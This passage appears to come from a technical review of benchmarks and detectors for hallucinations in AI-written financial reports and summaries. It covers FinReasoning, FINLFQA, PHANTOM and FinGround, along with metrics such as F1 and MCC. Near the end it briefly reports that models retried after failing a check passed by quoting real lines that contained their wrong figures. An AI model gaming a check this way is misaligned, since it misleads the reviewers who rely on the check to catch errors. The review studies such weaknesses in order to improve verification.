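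Haque and colleagues examined some of the 4.7% and found that rounding or conflicting sources explained most of those cases. For instance, the analysts wrote that Johnson & Johnson had bought Momenta Pharmaceuticals for $6 billion, but the price in the press release was $6.5 billion, a difference a reader might call rounding or a mistake. The published shares for Firm B are 51.1% verified, 2.3% unverifiable and 2.3% wrong, which add up to only 55.7%, so at least one of them must be a misprint.

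The comparison does not include a test in which people check the agents' and the analysts' claims by the same rules, so the evidence that analysts write deeper reports is stronger than the evidence that they write more accurate ones.

### Models that write well and proofread badly

A finished report does not reveal which skill failed. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *FinReasoning*, tested the skills separately, using 4,800 Chinese-language samples and 19 models. The samples fall into three tracks:

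- semantic consistency (1,800 samples): the model has to find, explain and correct one to three errors planted in a long financial text, such as a refinancing described as completed when it had only begun;
- data alignment (1,800): it has to query a database of Chinese share prices and company accounts in order to check statements, calculate indicators and apply rules;
- deep insight (1,200): it has to answer an open question about a passage from an industry research report.

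The insight grade covers 12 indicators in four groups of three. One group covers causes, including whether the causal chain is complete, and another covers facts, including the rigour of the calculations. The third covers critical thinking, comparison and balance, and the fourth covers structure. The table gives average scores out of 100 for some of the models.

| Model | Finding and fixing errors | Working with data | Insight |
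|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 58.2 | 74.2 | 91.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.6 | 70.9 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5 | 64.4 | 76.5 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-8B (small general model) | 38.7 | 63.2 | 57.9 |
| Fin-R1 (finance) | 22.8 | 48.2 | 73.7 |
| DianJin-R1-7B (finance) | 20.7 | 30.9 | 70.8 |
| TouchstoneGPT (finance) | 11.8 | 18.1 | 33.0 |

Two of the three finance-tuned models beat Qwen3-8B, a general model of similar size, by 13 to 16 points on insight but trailed it by 16 to 18 on finding and fixing errors. Fin-R1 scored higher on insight than the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 (67.6). TouchstoneGPT did badly on everything, so finance training did not guarantee a good insight score. Zhu and colleagues conclude that such training mostly teaches models to imitate financial language. This is consistent with Li and Liu's fine-tuned model, which wrote convincing results announcements around invented amounts.

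The insight scores are more suspect than the others because DeepSeek-V3 both wrote the reference answers and graded the models against them. Its grades counted for 60% of the score and Qwen3-235B's for 40%. The reference answers follow a set form: an opening sentence that frames the argument, a chain from event to mechanism to impact, and at least one counterpoint. A model that has learned this form may score higher than one that gives the same content more plainly.

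Zhu and colleagues had experts review the reference answers, and the two graders' scores correlated at 0.94. But both graders used the same reference answers, so a shared preference for the style of those answers would not lower the correlation. They also found that DeepSeek-V3 favoured models from its own family. This bias can't have been overwhelming, since DeepSeek-V3 itself came eighth on insight. Two experts reviewed a sample of the insight grades, and one rejected 13% of them and the other 15%.

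Small differences in the ranking also mean little because the reported scores are inconsistent. The main results give GPT-5 a score of 64.4 for finding and fixing errors, but an appendix gives a confidence interval of 50.8 to 52.9 for the same track. Discrepancies of that size are too small to explain the gap between the finance models' insight and their error-checking, although the bias towards a certain style could account for part of it.

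One low-scoring answer shows what the graders penalised. The passage described a Chinese policy to build up a few leading companies in energy storage and warned of fiercer competition, and the question asked when competition might defeat the policy. The model's answer, which scored 54, listed a recession, changes in government support, competing technologies and disrupted supply chains. Most of these would threaten almost any industry, so the answer largely fails the swap test. The reference answer explained how competition could defeat the policy. If capacity grows faster than demand, a price war forces even the strongest companies to cut prices at the expense of research, and their technical lead never becomes profit. It also compared the industry with solar panels and vehicle batteries, which had been through the same cycle.

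Among 7,490 low-scoring answers, the most common fault was a missing comparison with competitors or earlier cycles (1,816 cases), followed by weak calculation (1,608) and shallow causal reasoning (1,520). A prompt could request a comparison, but the model might not pick a relevant one.

In the data track, the model gave the right answer but cited the wrong records or fields as evidence in 32% of all attempts and 44% of attempts at calculations. An auditor who followed that evidence could not reproduce the correct number.

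### Attaching the right passage to an answer

*FINLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this skill on US filings. Annotators wrote 1,008 questions that compare two companies in the same industry, using parts of their 10-Qs from the same quarter. A model receives about 40 paragraphs and has to write a short answer. For each clause it must list the paragraphs that support it, add Python code for any calculation, and name the financial concepts it used.

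Long and colleagues compared the cited paragraphs with the ones that experts had chosen. Precision is the share of the model's citations that the experts also chose, recall is the share of the experts' paragraphs that the model cited, and F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the experts chose paragraphs 4, 11 and 27, and the model cited 4, 11, 12 and 30. Precision is 2/4 (50%), recall is 2/3 (67%), and F1 is 57%.

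That invented answer would have been slightly better than the real average. When GPT-4o added citations after writing its answer, it cited 78% of the experts' paragraphs, but only 49% of its citations were on their list, for an average F1 of 55.5%. The best F1 was 56.1%, by Llama 3.3 70B. Citing too many paragraphs is a milder fault than citing too few, since the reader still finds the evidence. The 49% precision also overstates how often the citations were wrong, because a paragraph missing from the experts' list may still support the claim. A 10-Q often repeats the same figure in the financial statements and the MD&A.

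The models performed about the same whether they added citations while writing or afterwards. Having a model criticise and revise its own answer did not help either, with GPT-4o's F1 going from 53.3% to 53.1%. In a sample of 150 GPT-4o outputs, the largest group of errors (25%) involved redundant, invalid or missing evidence. Errors in extracting or calculating numbers made up another 20%.

GPT-4o also served as the grader, and it gave its own answers 13.7 points out of 15 when it wrote the answer and the citations together. That score looks generous, because on average only 35% of the figures in those answers matched figures in the experts' answers, though some of the extra figures may be intermediate steps rather than errors. In a check against human experts, GPT-4o's grades for accuracy correlated with theirs at 0.81. The correlation was lowest, at 0.63, for whether the evidence supported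 the claims.

Newer models have replaced all eight that Long and colleagues tested, and the best current ones are much better at code and calculation. The results still support checking citations separately from answers, but they are a poor guide to the error rates of today's models.

### Newer models and agents

The four agents that Haque and colleagues tested ran on 2025 models. Two tests from 2026 cover later systems, but neither reports how many citations support the claims they are attached to.

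*FinanceHarness* (Xiao, Han and colleagues at Google, 2026) tests agents on 400 investment questions, each with a cutoff date. The agents could search an archive of more than 100 million web articles, but only those from before the cutoff. Gemini 3.5 Flash marked each report from 0 to 4 on about six criteria. Some criteria cover facts the agent could have found, and others cover later events that a good analysis might have anticipated. The table gives the share of available points earned.

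| Model with a search tool | All criteria | Findable facts | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% | 50.1% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.2% | 46.8% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.8% | 47.5% | 8.0% |

The best result was 44.9%, for Claude Opus 5 running in a system that Xiao and colleagues built with financial tools and workflows. The same system raised the score of a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, from 25.3% to 32.4%, close to the scores of the larger models in the table. Good tools can evidently make up for some of the difference in model size.

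The low scores for later events are hard to interpret because some events are unforeseeable and no analysts took the test for comparison. The scores for findable facts are more informative. Even Claude Opus 4.7 earned only half of those points, the score a report would get for partially addressing every criterion. The archive contains few company filings and no paid data, so a bank's own system might do better. The scoring also combines depth and support. A criterion earns one point for a mention and four for a fully grounded treatment, so a low score could mean thin analysis or thin evidence.

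Outside finance, *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) defines depth as how far a report follows a chain of related facts, and breadth as how many main directions it covers. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two, √(breadth × depth), so an agent with 80% breadth and 40% depth gets 57%, below the simple average of 60%. The best of 16 agents scored 57.04% overall. This definition of depth rewards knowledge about a subject, whereas GPT-5's instructions in the JPMorgan test reward a form of argument, so a report could do well on one and poorly on the other.

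The other financial test, *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), compared ten commercial products on 104 real questions from users of a Chinese financial research service. Models read the ten reports on each question and used them to write a total of 14,450 yes-or-no criteria. Luan and colleagues kept the 3,687 criteria on which three judge models agreed for every report, then dropped those that did not distinguish between reports, leaving 2,600. Kimi met 58.6% of these, Gemini 53.3%, ChatGPT 46.7% and Perplexity 22.2%. The researchers work for StepFun and FinStep, and one of the ten products was an unnamed internal system, which placed fourth.

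All ten reports met 1,056 of the 1,087 criteria that did not distinguish between reports. So when models list the strengths of a set of AI-written reports, many of those strengths are common to every report. A firm that had a model write its checklist could easily end up with one that every report passes.

Insight was also the hardest quality to judge consistently. When one model repeated the same grading three times, its verdicts varied on 10.0% of the criteria for insight and 6.9% of those for following instructions. Because the criteria came from the products' reports, a report could earn no credit for an idea that none of the ten products had included, and a professional report with an original argument might have scored no better than Kimi's.

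## Detecting unsupported statements

A research report can contain hundreds of claims, and few readers will look up each one. A detector is a program or model that does a first check by labelling each statement as supported or unsupported by a source. The main kinds of detector work differently, and sentence (b) of the invented summary, "Revenue rose 6%", is useful for comparing them because the filing gives 4%.

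### From input to verdict

*FinReflectKG* (Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested several kinds of detector on 10-K filings, including an entailment model, which takes two texts and estimates whether the first entails the second. Given the filing's "Revenue rose 4%" and the summary's "Revenue rose 6%", it might return probabilities of 0.05 for entailment (supported), 0.15 for neutral (unverifiable) and 0.80 for contradiction (contradicted). A threshold then turns the probabilities into a yes or no.

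A trained classifier returns a single score between 0 and 1 instead of using the three-way split. It learns from labelled examples, each made up of a source, a question and an answer. The score doesn't show which part of the answer is wrong, but a span detector marks the words that lack support. In sentence (b), it should mark only "6%", so a reviewer knows exactly what to look up.

Embedding similarity is cheaper. A small model turns each line of the source, and the answer, into a list of numbers (a vector), so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The detector compares the answer's vector *a* with each line's vector *b*:

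similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A statement's score can be the highest similarity between its vector and that of any line in the source. In financial text, a wrong figure will probably pass this check, because sentences such as "Revenue rose 6%" and "Revenue rose 4%" differ by one digit and so will have very close vectors.

Another approach ignores the source and asks the writing model the same question many times. A model that has found the figure should keep giving it, while one that is guessing should vary. To measure the variation, software groups the answers by meaning and calculates the semantic entropy, where p is each group's share of the answers:

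semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

If seven of ten answers give 4% and three give 6%, the entropy is 0.61. If all ten give 6%, the entropy is zero, whether or not 6% is correct.

An LLM judge receives the source, the statement and written instructions, and returns a label or a grade. Kumar and colleagues had their judges score answers from 1 to 5, then converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The judges that graded the depth of research reports worked similarly, but rated the quality of the analysis. Detectors can also combine methods. For example, the system by Guo and colleagues uses a different check for each type of claim.

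### Precision, recall and false alarms

Suppose a detector checks 200 claims, of which 40 are unsupported.

| Invented example | Unsupported claims | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false positives, FP) |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 140 (true negatives, TN) |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Recall is the share of unsupported claims that the detector flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. F1 combines the two as it does for citations, and comes to 0.67.

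F1 depends on which class the researchers set out to find. If they count "supported" as the positive class, precision becomes 140/150 and recall 140/160, and the F1 of the same detector rises to 0.90. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this problem because it uses all four cells and treats the two classes alike:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient here is (4,200 − 200) / √(50 × 40 × 160 × 150), or 0.58. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A detector that approved everything would catch no unsupported claims, but its F1 for supported claims would still be 0.89.

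Precision also depends on how common errors are. If only 20 claims in 1,000 were unsupported, the same detector would flag 15 of them along with about 122 of the 980 supported claims, and its precision would drop to 11%. So as the writing model improves, reviewers spend a larger share of their time checking false alarms unless the detector's false alarm rate falls too.

### Long filings and planted errors

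*PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for hallucination detectors built from SEC filings. *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) reuses the test and describes how it works. Each item begins with a passage of about 500 tokens from an annual report (10-K), a report of a major event (8-K), a fund prospectus summary (497K) or a proxy statement, which companies send to shareholders before a vote. Llama 3.3 70B wrote faithful and hallucinated answers to questions about the passages, and human experts checked some of the items.

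Ji and colleagues then lengthened the documents to between 2,000 and 30,000 tokens by surrounding each passage with real text from filings, placing the passage at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. The question and answer stayed the same, so any change in a detector's output should come from the length or the position.

Detection was worse in longer documents and also depended on where the evidence appeared. Earlier research found that models answering questions use the middle of a long text less than its beginning and end, although a recent replication did not always find this.

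*PHANTOM (NeurIPS 2025)*, a review on the accounting site Beancount.io (Thrift, 2026), reports scores for the original short passages. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached an F1 of 0.882 when it reasoned before answering, and a version that did not reason reached 0.848. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.916, but it had written the answers it was judging. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did only slightly better than random guessing. These scores are second-hand, so they are best taken as approximate.

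Ji and colleagues found that fine-tuning open models on PHANTOM improved detection, and Chen, Zhu and Wang describe the gain for a 7-billion-parameter model as substantial. But a model may be able to achieve part of that gain by using answer length, without learning to check answers against filings. In 15,443 pairs of answers, Chen, Zhu and Wang found that the hallucinated ones averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. The shortest hallucinated answer had 28 words, while half of the faithful answers had 25 or fewer. A program that approved every answer under 28 words would therefore pass more than half of the faithful answers and none of the hallucinated ones. It isn't known whether the fine-tuned models learned this shortcut.

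Planted errors are generally easier to detect than natural ones. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues at Amazon (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as a detector. Its F1 score was 0.996 on a general test whose errors a model had written on request, but 0.67 and 0.66 on two tests with errors that models had made naturally. An LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.83 on the planted errors and between 0.62 and 0.69 on three sets of natural ones. On the newest set, it caught 82% of the errors, but 40% of its flags were false alarms.

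On that set, the judge's F1 was 0.72 for sources of 1,000 to 5,000 characters and 0.62 for longer ones, while the fine-tuned model's fell from 0.70 to 0.50. The questions differed between the length groups, so length may not explain the whole drop. Five thousand characters is only a few pages, far less than a 10-K. None of the material was financial, and stronger judges have since come out, but the gap between planted and natural errors is a good reason to discount high scores on PHANTOM.

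### Errors that detectors miss

Ji and colleagues classify 81.3% of PHANTOM's errors as misrepresenting the source, 17.9% as unverifiable and 0.8% as contradicting it. A single score for all of these errors together doesn't show which kinds a detector misses. Chen, Zhu and Wang therefore had a model write nine kinds of hallucinated answer, confirmed each answer with a second check, and ran an LLM detector on them. The table shows the share of answers that the detector judged faithful for seven of the nine kinds.

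| Kind of error | Missed |
|---|---|
| Invented or altered regulatory requirement | 5.3% |
| Wrong number | 6.8% |
| Wrong date or period | 11.1% |
| Wrong name | 17.6% |
| Unsupported inference | 26.4% |
| Reasoning error | 38.2% |
| Error in PHANTOM's original style | 46.8% |

The order is plausible, since a wrong number contradicts a specific place in the source, while a bad inference may not. The exact rates are less certain because another table in the paper gives different rates for the same detector, including no missed date errors.

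Chen, Zhu and Wang found that the detector missed between 19% and 24% of errors regardless of document length, which conflicts with Ji and colleagues' result. One possible reason is that the detector relied on something other than the document. Their improved version could do this because its prompt included the correct answer. That version raised accuracy from 80.2% to 95.6%, but a detector in real use would not have the correct answer. Accuracy was also a poor measure because 3,654 of the 4,086 answers were hallucinated, so a program that flagged every answer would have scored 89%, well above the original detector's 80.2%.

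### When extra evidence hurts

Some systems extract facts from filings in advance and store them as triplets of subject, relation and object, such as "Procter & Gamble, guides on, 4% for fiscal 2024". A detector could use these as extra evidence. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 10-K pages from S&P 100 companies. Qwen3-235B wrote questions and answers from each page and five to seven of its triplets. Nine in-house engineers and researchers then marked the answers, one person per answer. Of the 755 answers that remained, 513 were grounded and 242 were hallucinated.

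Each detector judged every answer twice, first from the page alone and then from the page with triplets. No one had corrected the triplets, so they still contained any errors from the extraction.

| Detector | F1, page only | F1, with triplets | MCC, page only | MCC, with triplets | Fall in MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (Qwen3-235B) | 0.863 | 0.818 | 0.505 | 0.205 | 59% |
| LLM judge (GPT-OSS-120B) | 0.849 | 0.806 | 0.493 | 0.159 | 68% |
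| Fine-tuned LLM judge (Lynx-8B) | 0.831 | 0.809 | 0.374 | 0.185 | 51% |
| Trained classifier (Vectara) | 0.848 | 0.810 | 0.435 | 0.242 | 44% |
| Span detector (LettuceDetect) | 0.827 | 0.809 | 0.343 | 0.054 | 84% |
| Entailment model (DeBERTa-v3) | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.177 | 0.117 | 34% |
| Embedding similarity (Qwen) | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.317 | 0.288 | 9% |
| Embedding similarity (Stella) | 0.820 | 0.809 | 0.304 | 0.264 | 13% |

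Kumar and colleagues describe the judges and the embedding methods as the best performers on clean input, with F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.86, although Vectara's classifier beat both embedding models. But because 68% of the answers were grounded, approving every answer gives an F1 of 0.81. The entailment model, which approved 98% of the answers, scored exactly that. With triplets added, most of the detectors also scored about 0.81, and their MCC shows how little they were still detecting. Even the page-only figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each detector's threshold on the same answers they used for scoring.

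The triplets changed 113 of the Qwen judge's verdicts, correcting 20 and making 93 wrong. The most common error in the harmful triplets was attaching a fact to the wrong period. Others contained invented entities, wrong figures or material from elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the judges relied more on the structured facts than on the prose, even when the two conflicted.

The design of the test probably added to the damage. Suppose a triplet for the invented company wrongly gives revenue growth as 6%, and the model that writes the answer repeats that figure. The page gives 4%, so a detector with only the page should flag the answer, but a detector that also has the triplet will see a figure that appears to confirm the answer. The same thing could happen in any system that uses the same extracted facts to write and check answers, so a detector should probably have only the original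 page until someone has checked the facts.

The embedding methods may have held up because they look for the line closest to the answer, and a few extra lines rarely change which line that is. But they were weak to begin with. The highest MCC with triplets was 0.288, which is too low for a bank to rely on.

### Detectors without the source

Pawar and colleagues studied detectors for use when no trusted source is available. Some detectors used semantic entropy, and others used the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words. The researchers also trained classifiers that combined the two signals. One of their seven tests used summaries of invented financial texts, each about 500 words long, on subjects such as mergers and money-laundering cases. The texts were designed to include similar names and figures that a model might confuse.

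For labelling the summaries, Pawar and colleagues defined ten types of error. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | The acquired business brought in $30 million. | The older business brought in $30 million. |
| Numerical error | Revenue rose 4%. | Revenue rose 6%. |
| Negation flip | Directors did not back a share buyback. | Directors backed a share buyback. |
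| Temporal confusion | A plant will close next year. | A plant closed this year. |
| Causal fabrication | Prices fell. Separately, sales rose. | Lower prices raised sales. |
| Unsupported inference | Debt rose 3%. | Rising debt points to financial strain. |
| Detail fabrication | A large customer left. | A large carmaker left. |
| Merging claims | A plant opened in Ohio and a laboratory in Texas. | Plants opened in Ohio and Texas. |
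| Omission of qualifiers | The company may buy a rival. | The company will buy a rival. |
| Over-generalisation | Sales rose 9% in Canada. | Sales rose 9%. |

Repeated sampling almost completely failed to detect hallucinations in these summaries. In 99% of the hallucinated cases, all the sampled summaries were grouped as having the same meaning, so the semantic entropy was zero. When a model makes an error about a text it has been given, it apparently tends to repeat the same error across samples.

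Pawar and colleagues scored the methods by AUROC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen hallucinated summary a higher score than a faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5. For summaries by GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the 13 methods reached 0.52. One method that used word probabilities scored 0.61 for GPT-4.1-mini in one run and 0.31 when the researchers generated the summaries again. The best result, 0.75 for GPT-5.4, came from measuring how similar the samples were to one another. The same measure scored 0.47 for GPT-4.1-mini.

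The methods did better on finance and law questions that models answered from memory, where the best scores ranged from 0.61 for Llama to 0.80 for GPT-5.1. This may be because a model tends to give a date with less confidence when it has only partly memorized it.

The poor results for summaries may partly reflect poor labels. GPT-4.1 checked each summary against its source twice, and the summary counted as hallucinated if either check found an error. A false alarm in either check would have mislabelled a faithful summary. The texts were also designed to cause mistakes. Still, a summary of a filing always has a source to check against, so there is little reason to use a method that ignores it.

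### Hallucination rates from a detector

Detectors can also be used to compare language models. Vectara, which sells a hallucination detector, uses it to run a public leaderboard. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles on subjects including law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens. The detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. When Vectara launched this version, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. The newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both above 10%. Newer models have since replaced them.

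These rates are per summary, not per claim. If each claim in a 20-claim summary has a 1% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, about 18% of such summaries will contain at least one unsupported claim. A model that writes longer summaries can therefore have a higher rate even if each of its claims is no more likely to be unsupported.

The detector's mistakes also affect the reported rates. If 2% of a model's summaries contain an error, and the detector finds 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the faithful ones, it would report a rate of 6.5%, and about three-quarters of the flagged summaries would be faithful. Vectara keeps the articles private, so outsiders can't easily check how often this happens. Kumar and colleagues measured an MCC of 0.435 for a Vectara classifier on 10-K answers, which suggests that the mistakes could matter, but the leaderboard uses Vectara's commercial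 detector, and that may be better.

### Generic sentences and omissions

Even a perfect detector of unsupported statements would pass sentence (d), "The company continues to focus on growth in a changing market", because the filing supports it. Research on detectors mostly leaves out generic text like this. For example, Kumar and colleagues' reviewers discarded 59 questions before any detector ran, usually because the questions were too simple or too vague. Flagging (d) requires a separate test, such as the swap test.

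Detectors can catch some omissions, such as a dropped qualifier that creates a false claim. If the filing says only that the company may buy a rival, "The company will buy a rival" is unsupported. But a detector has nothing to flag in sentence (a), which omits the acquisition without making a false claim.

Reversing an entailment model's inputs could help detect omissions, because the model would then test whether the summary supports each fact in the filing. If the summary left out "An acquisition contributed $30 million", the model would mark that fact as unsupported. But it would do the same for nearly every other fact in the filing, since a summary has to leave most of them out. It is hard to decide which missing facts would change a reader's view of the company, and a verdict of "supported" or "unsupported" doesn't help with that.

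## Checking and rewriting claims before the reader sees them

A system that flags sentence (b), "Revenue rose 6%", can delete it, correct it, or leave it in with a warning. Deleting and correcting both lower the hallucination rate, but only correcting gives the reader the right figure. Guo and colleagues measured the difference with FinGround, which checks each claim in an answer about a filing before showing the answer.

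### From a question to a corrected claim

Suppose someone asks FinGround for the invented company's gross margin, and the model again divides by the prior year's revenue and answers "Gross margin was 41.6%" instead of 40%. The system works in five steps:

1. It searches the filing. For a question of moderate difficulty, it scores tables by how closely the question matches their cells (with a weight of 0.6) and their column headings (0.4). The headings matter here because nothing else distinguishes this year's revenue from last year's.
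2. After the model has written its answer, the system splits the answer into atomic claims and assigns each to one of six types.
3. It pairs each claim with evidence from the filing. Guo and colleagues estimate that about 13% of these pairings are wrong.
4. It labels each claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable. For a margin, it picks the formula from a library of 47, takes 208,000 and 520,000 from the table, and gets 40%. It allows a difference of 0.5% for rounding, so 41.6% fails.
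5. It rewrites the failed claim as "Gross margin was 40%" and cites the table row and column. If three or more claims fail, it rewrites the whole answer.

Each type of claim gets its own check. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Revenue was $520 million. | Compare the value with the table cell |
| Temporal | Revenue fell in the third quarter. | Compare the period |
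| Entity-attribute | Ann Lee is the finance chief. | Match the name with the role |
| Comparative | Revenue rose 4%. | Recompute the change |
| Regulatory | An SEC rule requires this disclosure. | Look up the rule |
| Computational | Gross margin was 41.6%. | Rebuild the formula and recompute |

Recomputing helps only if the system picks the right inputs. If it also took revenue from the prior-year column, it would get 41.6% and confirm the error.

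### What the checking adds

Guo and colleagues compared FinGround with GPT-4o prompted to reason step by step. They tested both on FinanceBench and two larger sets of questions. FinQA requires calculations on figures from earnings reports, and TAT-QA combines tables with text. In the table, accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly.

| Questions | Hallucination rate, GPT-4o | Hallucination rate, FinGround | Accuracy, GPT-4o | Accuracy, FinGround |
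|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 18.6% | 3.6% | 73.4% | 75.1% |
| TAT-QA | 15.2% | 3.8% | 77.1% | 78.3% |
| FinanceBench | 22.4% | 4.9% | 65.2% | 67.9% |

About half of FinGround's improvement on FinQA comes from better search. GPT-4o's hallucination rate fell from 18.6% to 11.3% when it received the passages FinGround's search had found. Checking and rewriting account for the remaining drop to 3.6%.

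The checking did not produce more right answers, though. Given the same passages, GPT-4o answered 75.8% of the FinQA questions correctly and FinGround answered 75.1%. FinGround still got a quarter of the questions wrong, although fewer than 4% of its claims were unsupported. The answers in Guo and colleagues' own test set contain about four claims each. At that length, unsupported claims could appear in at most about 14% of the answers, so many of the wrong answers probably contained only supported claims, such as the right figure for the wrong year. Some of the answer keys are also wrong. *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) reviewed 100 errors on FinQA and attributed 7% to faulty or ambiguous questions and answers.

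In the test set of 1,200 answers by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, computational claims were unsupported most often, at 28.4%, compared with 22.1% of comparative claims, 19.7% of numerical claims and 8.3% of regulatory claims. When Guo and colleagues removed FinGround's six claim types and checked every claim the same way, its hallucination rate doubled to 7.2% on FinQA and rose to 11.7% on FinanceBench.

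These results depend heavily on one family of models. GPT-4o wrote many of the test answers and labelled the 3,200 examples that trained FinGround's detector. Financial experts labelled 200 of the test answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 94.1% of verdicts, so its labels seem reasonable. But the detector's F1 score fell by three to four points on answers by Llama 3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have replaced all of these, and a current model that calculates in code would leave fewer errors to repair. The filings were all American and in English.

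It is also unclear whether people or FinGround's own detector classified the claims behind the published rates. If the detector did, any error it missed would have been counted as supported.

Guo and colleagues also ran a four-week pilot in which 24 analysts at one financial firm asked the system 1,847 questions about 43 filings. Twenty analysts rated the system at least 4 out of 5 for practical use. They most valued explanations that set the two conflicting figures side by side, and they preferred citations of a table cell to citations of a paragraph. The analysts reported 27 errors that the system missed, more than half of them in computational claims whose inputs the search had not retrieved. The paper reports a miss rate of 3.8% without giving a denominator, while 27 out of 1,847 questions is 1.5%. Neither figure includes errors that the analysts themselves failed to notice. The pilot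 had no control group, so it can't show whether the system made analysts faster or more accurate.

### Deleting a claim or rewriting it

FinGround's delete-only mode, which deletes failed claims instead of rewriting them, had the same hallucination rates as rewriting, but its accuracy was lower by 4.9 points on FinQA, 5.6 on TAT-QA and 9.5 on FinanceBench. Guo and colleagues give the average drop as 7.4 points, although the three drops average 6.7. On all three datasets, the delete-only mode answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-4o did with no checking. That makes sense for questions that ask for a single figure, because deleting a wrong figure leaves no answer.

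Rewriting can introduce new errors, as it did in 4.1% of 300 rewritten claims. In one example, the model had claimed that a company's operating margin improved by 3.2 percentage points. According to the filing, operating income was $12.1 billion on revenue of $52.3 billion, compared with $10.8 billion on $49.1 billion a year earlier, so the margin had risen from 22.0% to 23.1%, or by 1.1 points. The rewritten claim put the increase at 1.2 points, which was much closer but still wrong.

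Rewriting can introduce new errors, so its hallucination rate should be slightly higher than that of deletion, by about 0.3 percentage points on FinQA if the system rewrites about 8% of all claims. The published rates are identical, so they probably leave these errors out. New errors were also more common when more claims were rewritten, appearing in 7.9% of answers with two rewritten claims and 14.3% of those with three or more. Rewriting the whole answer when three or more claims needed repair lowered the share to 8.6%, but with only about 30 answers the difference could be chance.

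Asking a model to try again can also lead it to pass the check without fixing the mistake. Nandula tested this with the small open models that had to quote a line from the filing for each figure. When an answer failed a check, the program told the model which one and asked once more. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 3.9 points, but the number of wrong answers that passed every check never fell, and for four of the ten models it rose significantly. Llama 3.1 8B gained 34 right answers, but also 22 wrong ones that passed. A model can pass by quoting a real line that happens to contain its wrong figure. FinGround's recomputation is harder to pass this way because the result has to follow from a formula.

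### Measuring support and coverage together

Without (b) and (c), the invented summary has a hallucination rate of zero but doesn't explain the growth. If the system also wrongly deleted (a), the rate would still be zero, and only the platitude in (d) would remain.

Support therefore needs to be measured alongside coverage, the share of the source's important facts that the summary includes. Suppose an analyst decides that any summary of this filing should contain four facts: revenue was $520 million, it rose 4%, an acquisition contributed $30 million, and revenue would have fallen 2% without the acquisition. The table treats support as precision and coverage as recall, combines them in an F1 score, and counts (a) as two claims.

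| Version of the summary | Support | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | 60% | 50% | 0.55 |
| (b) and (c) deleted | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| Only (d) left | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| (b) deleted, (c) rewritten as "An acquisition contributed $30 million." | 100% | 75% | 0.86 |

FinGround could plausibly produce the last version, because its second search looks for the reasons behind the growth and might find the acquisition. A method that only deletes claims can't add a fact that the first draft left out.

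Several recent methods measure both support and coverage. *SAUCE* (2026) grades summaries of conversations by the share of the summary's facts that the conversation supports and the share of the conversation's facts that the summary covers. It has a model extract only the key facts, because a full list from a ten-minute recording often exceeds 100 facts. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) combines support and coverage in an F1 score, but it assumes that every claim in the input belongs in the output, which is never true of a 10-K. *Beyond Precision* (2026) weights each fact by its relevance and salience. That seems the best fit for filings, where omitting an acquisition is far worse than omitting the head office address, but someone still has to choose the weights.

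The most direct evidence from finance comes from Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company. Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification*, trained small models to describe financial data from retrieved documents. Another model split each answer into facts made up of an entity, a measure, a value and a date, and checked them against the documents. The training reward was the average of two parts:

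- support: a score that starts at 1 and shrinks with each unsupported fact, up to a limit;
- coverage: 1 if the answer contains at least as many facts as the untrained model's answer, and 0 otherwise.

On 1,461 public questions about shares, this training raised Qwen3-8B's faithfulness score from 86.5 to 89.5 out of 100, while the number of facts per answer barely changed (13.4 before, 13.5 after). Without the coverage reward, training for support alone raised faithfulness almost as much, to 89.0, but cut answers to 12.0 facts. On Ant Group's own data, however, even the model trained for support alone included slightly more facts than the untrained one.

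The coverage reward counts facts without weighing their importance, so a model could satisfy it with trivial ones. But the training penalised invented figures, unlike Li and Liu's fine-tuning on writing examples. Asking for caveats in the prompt is an easier way to raise coverage, and it lowered the flip rate in Lee and colleagues' test.

### The price of a guarantee

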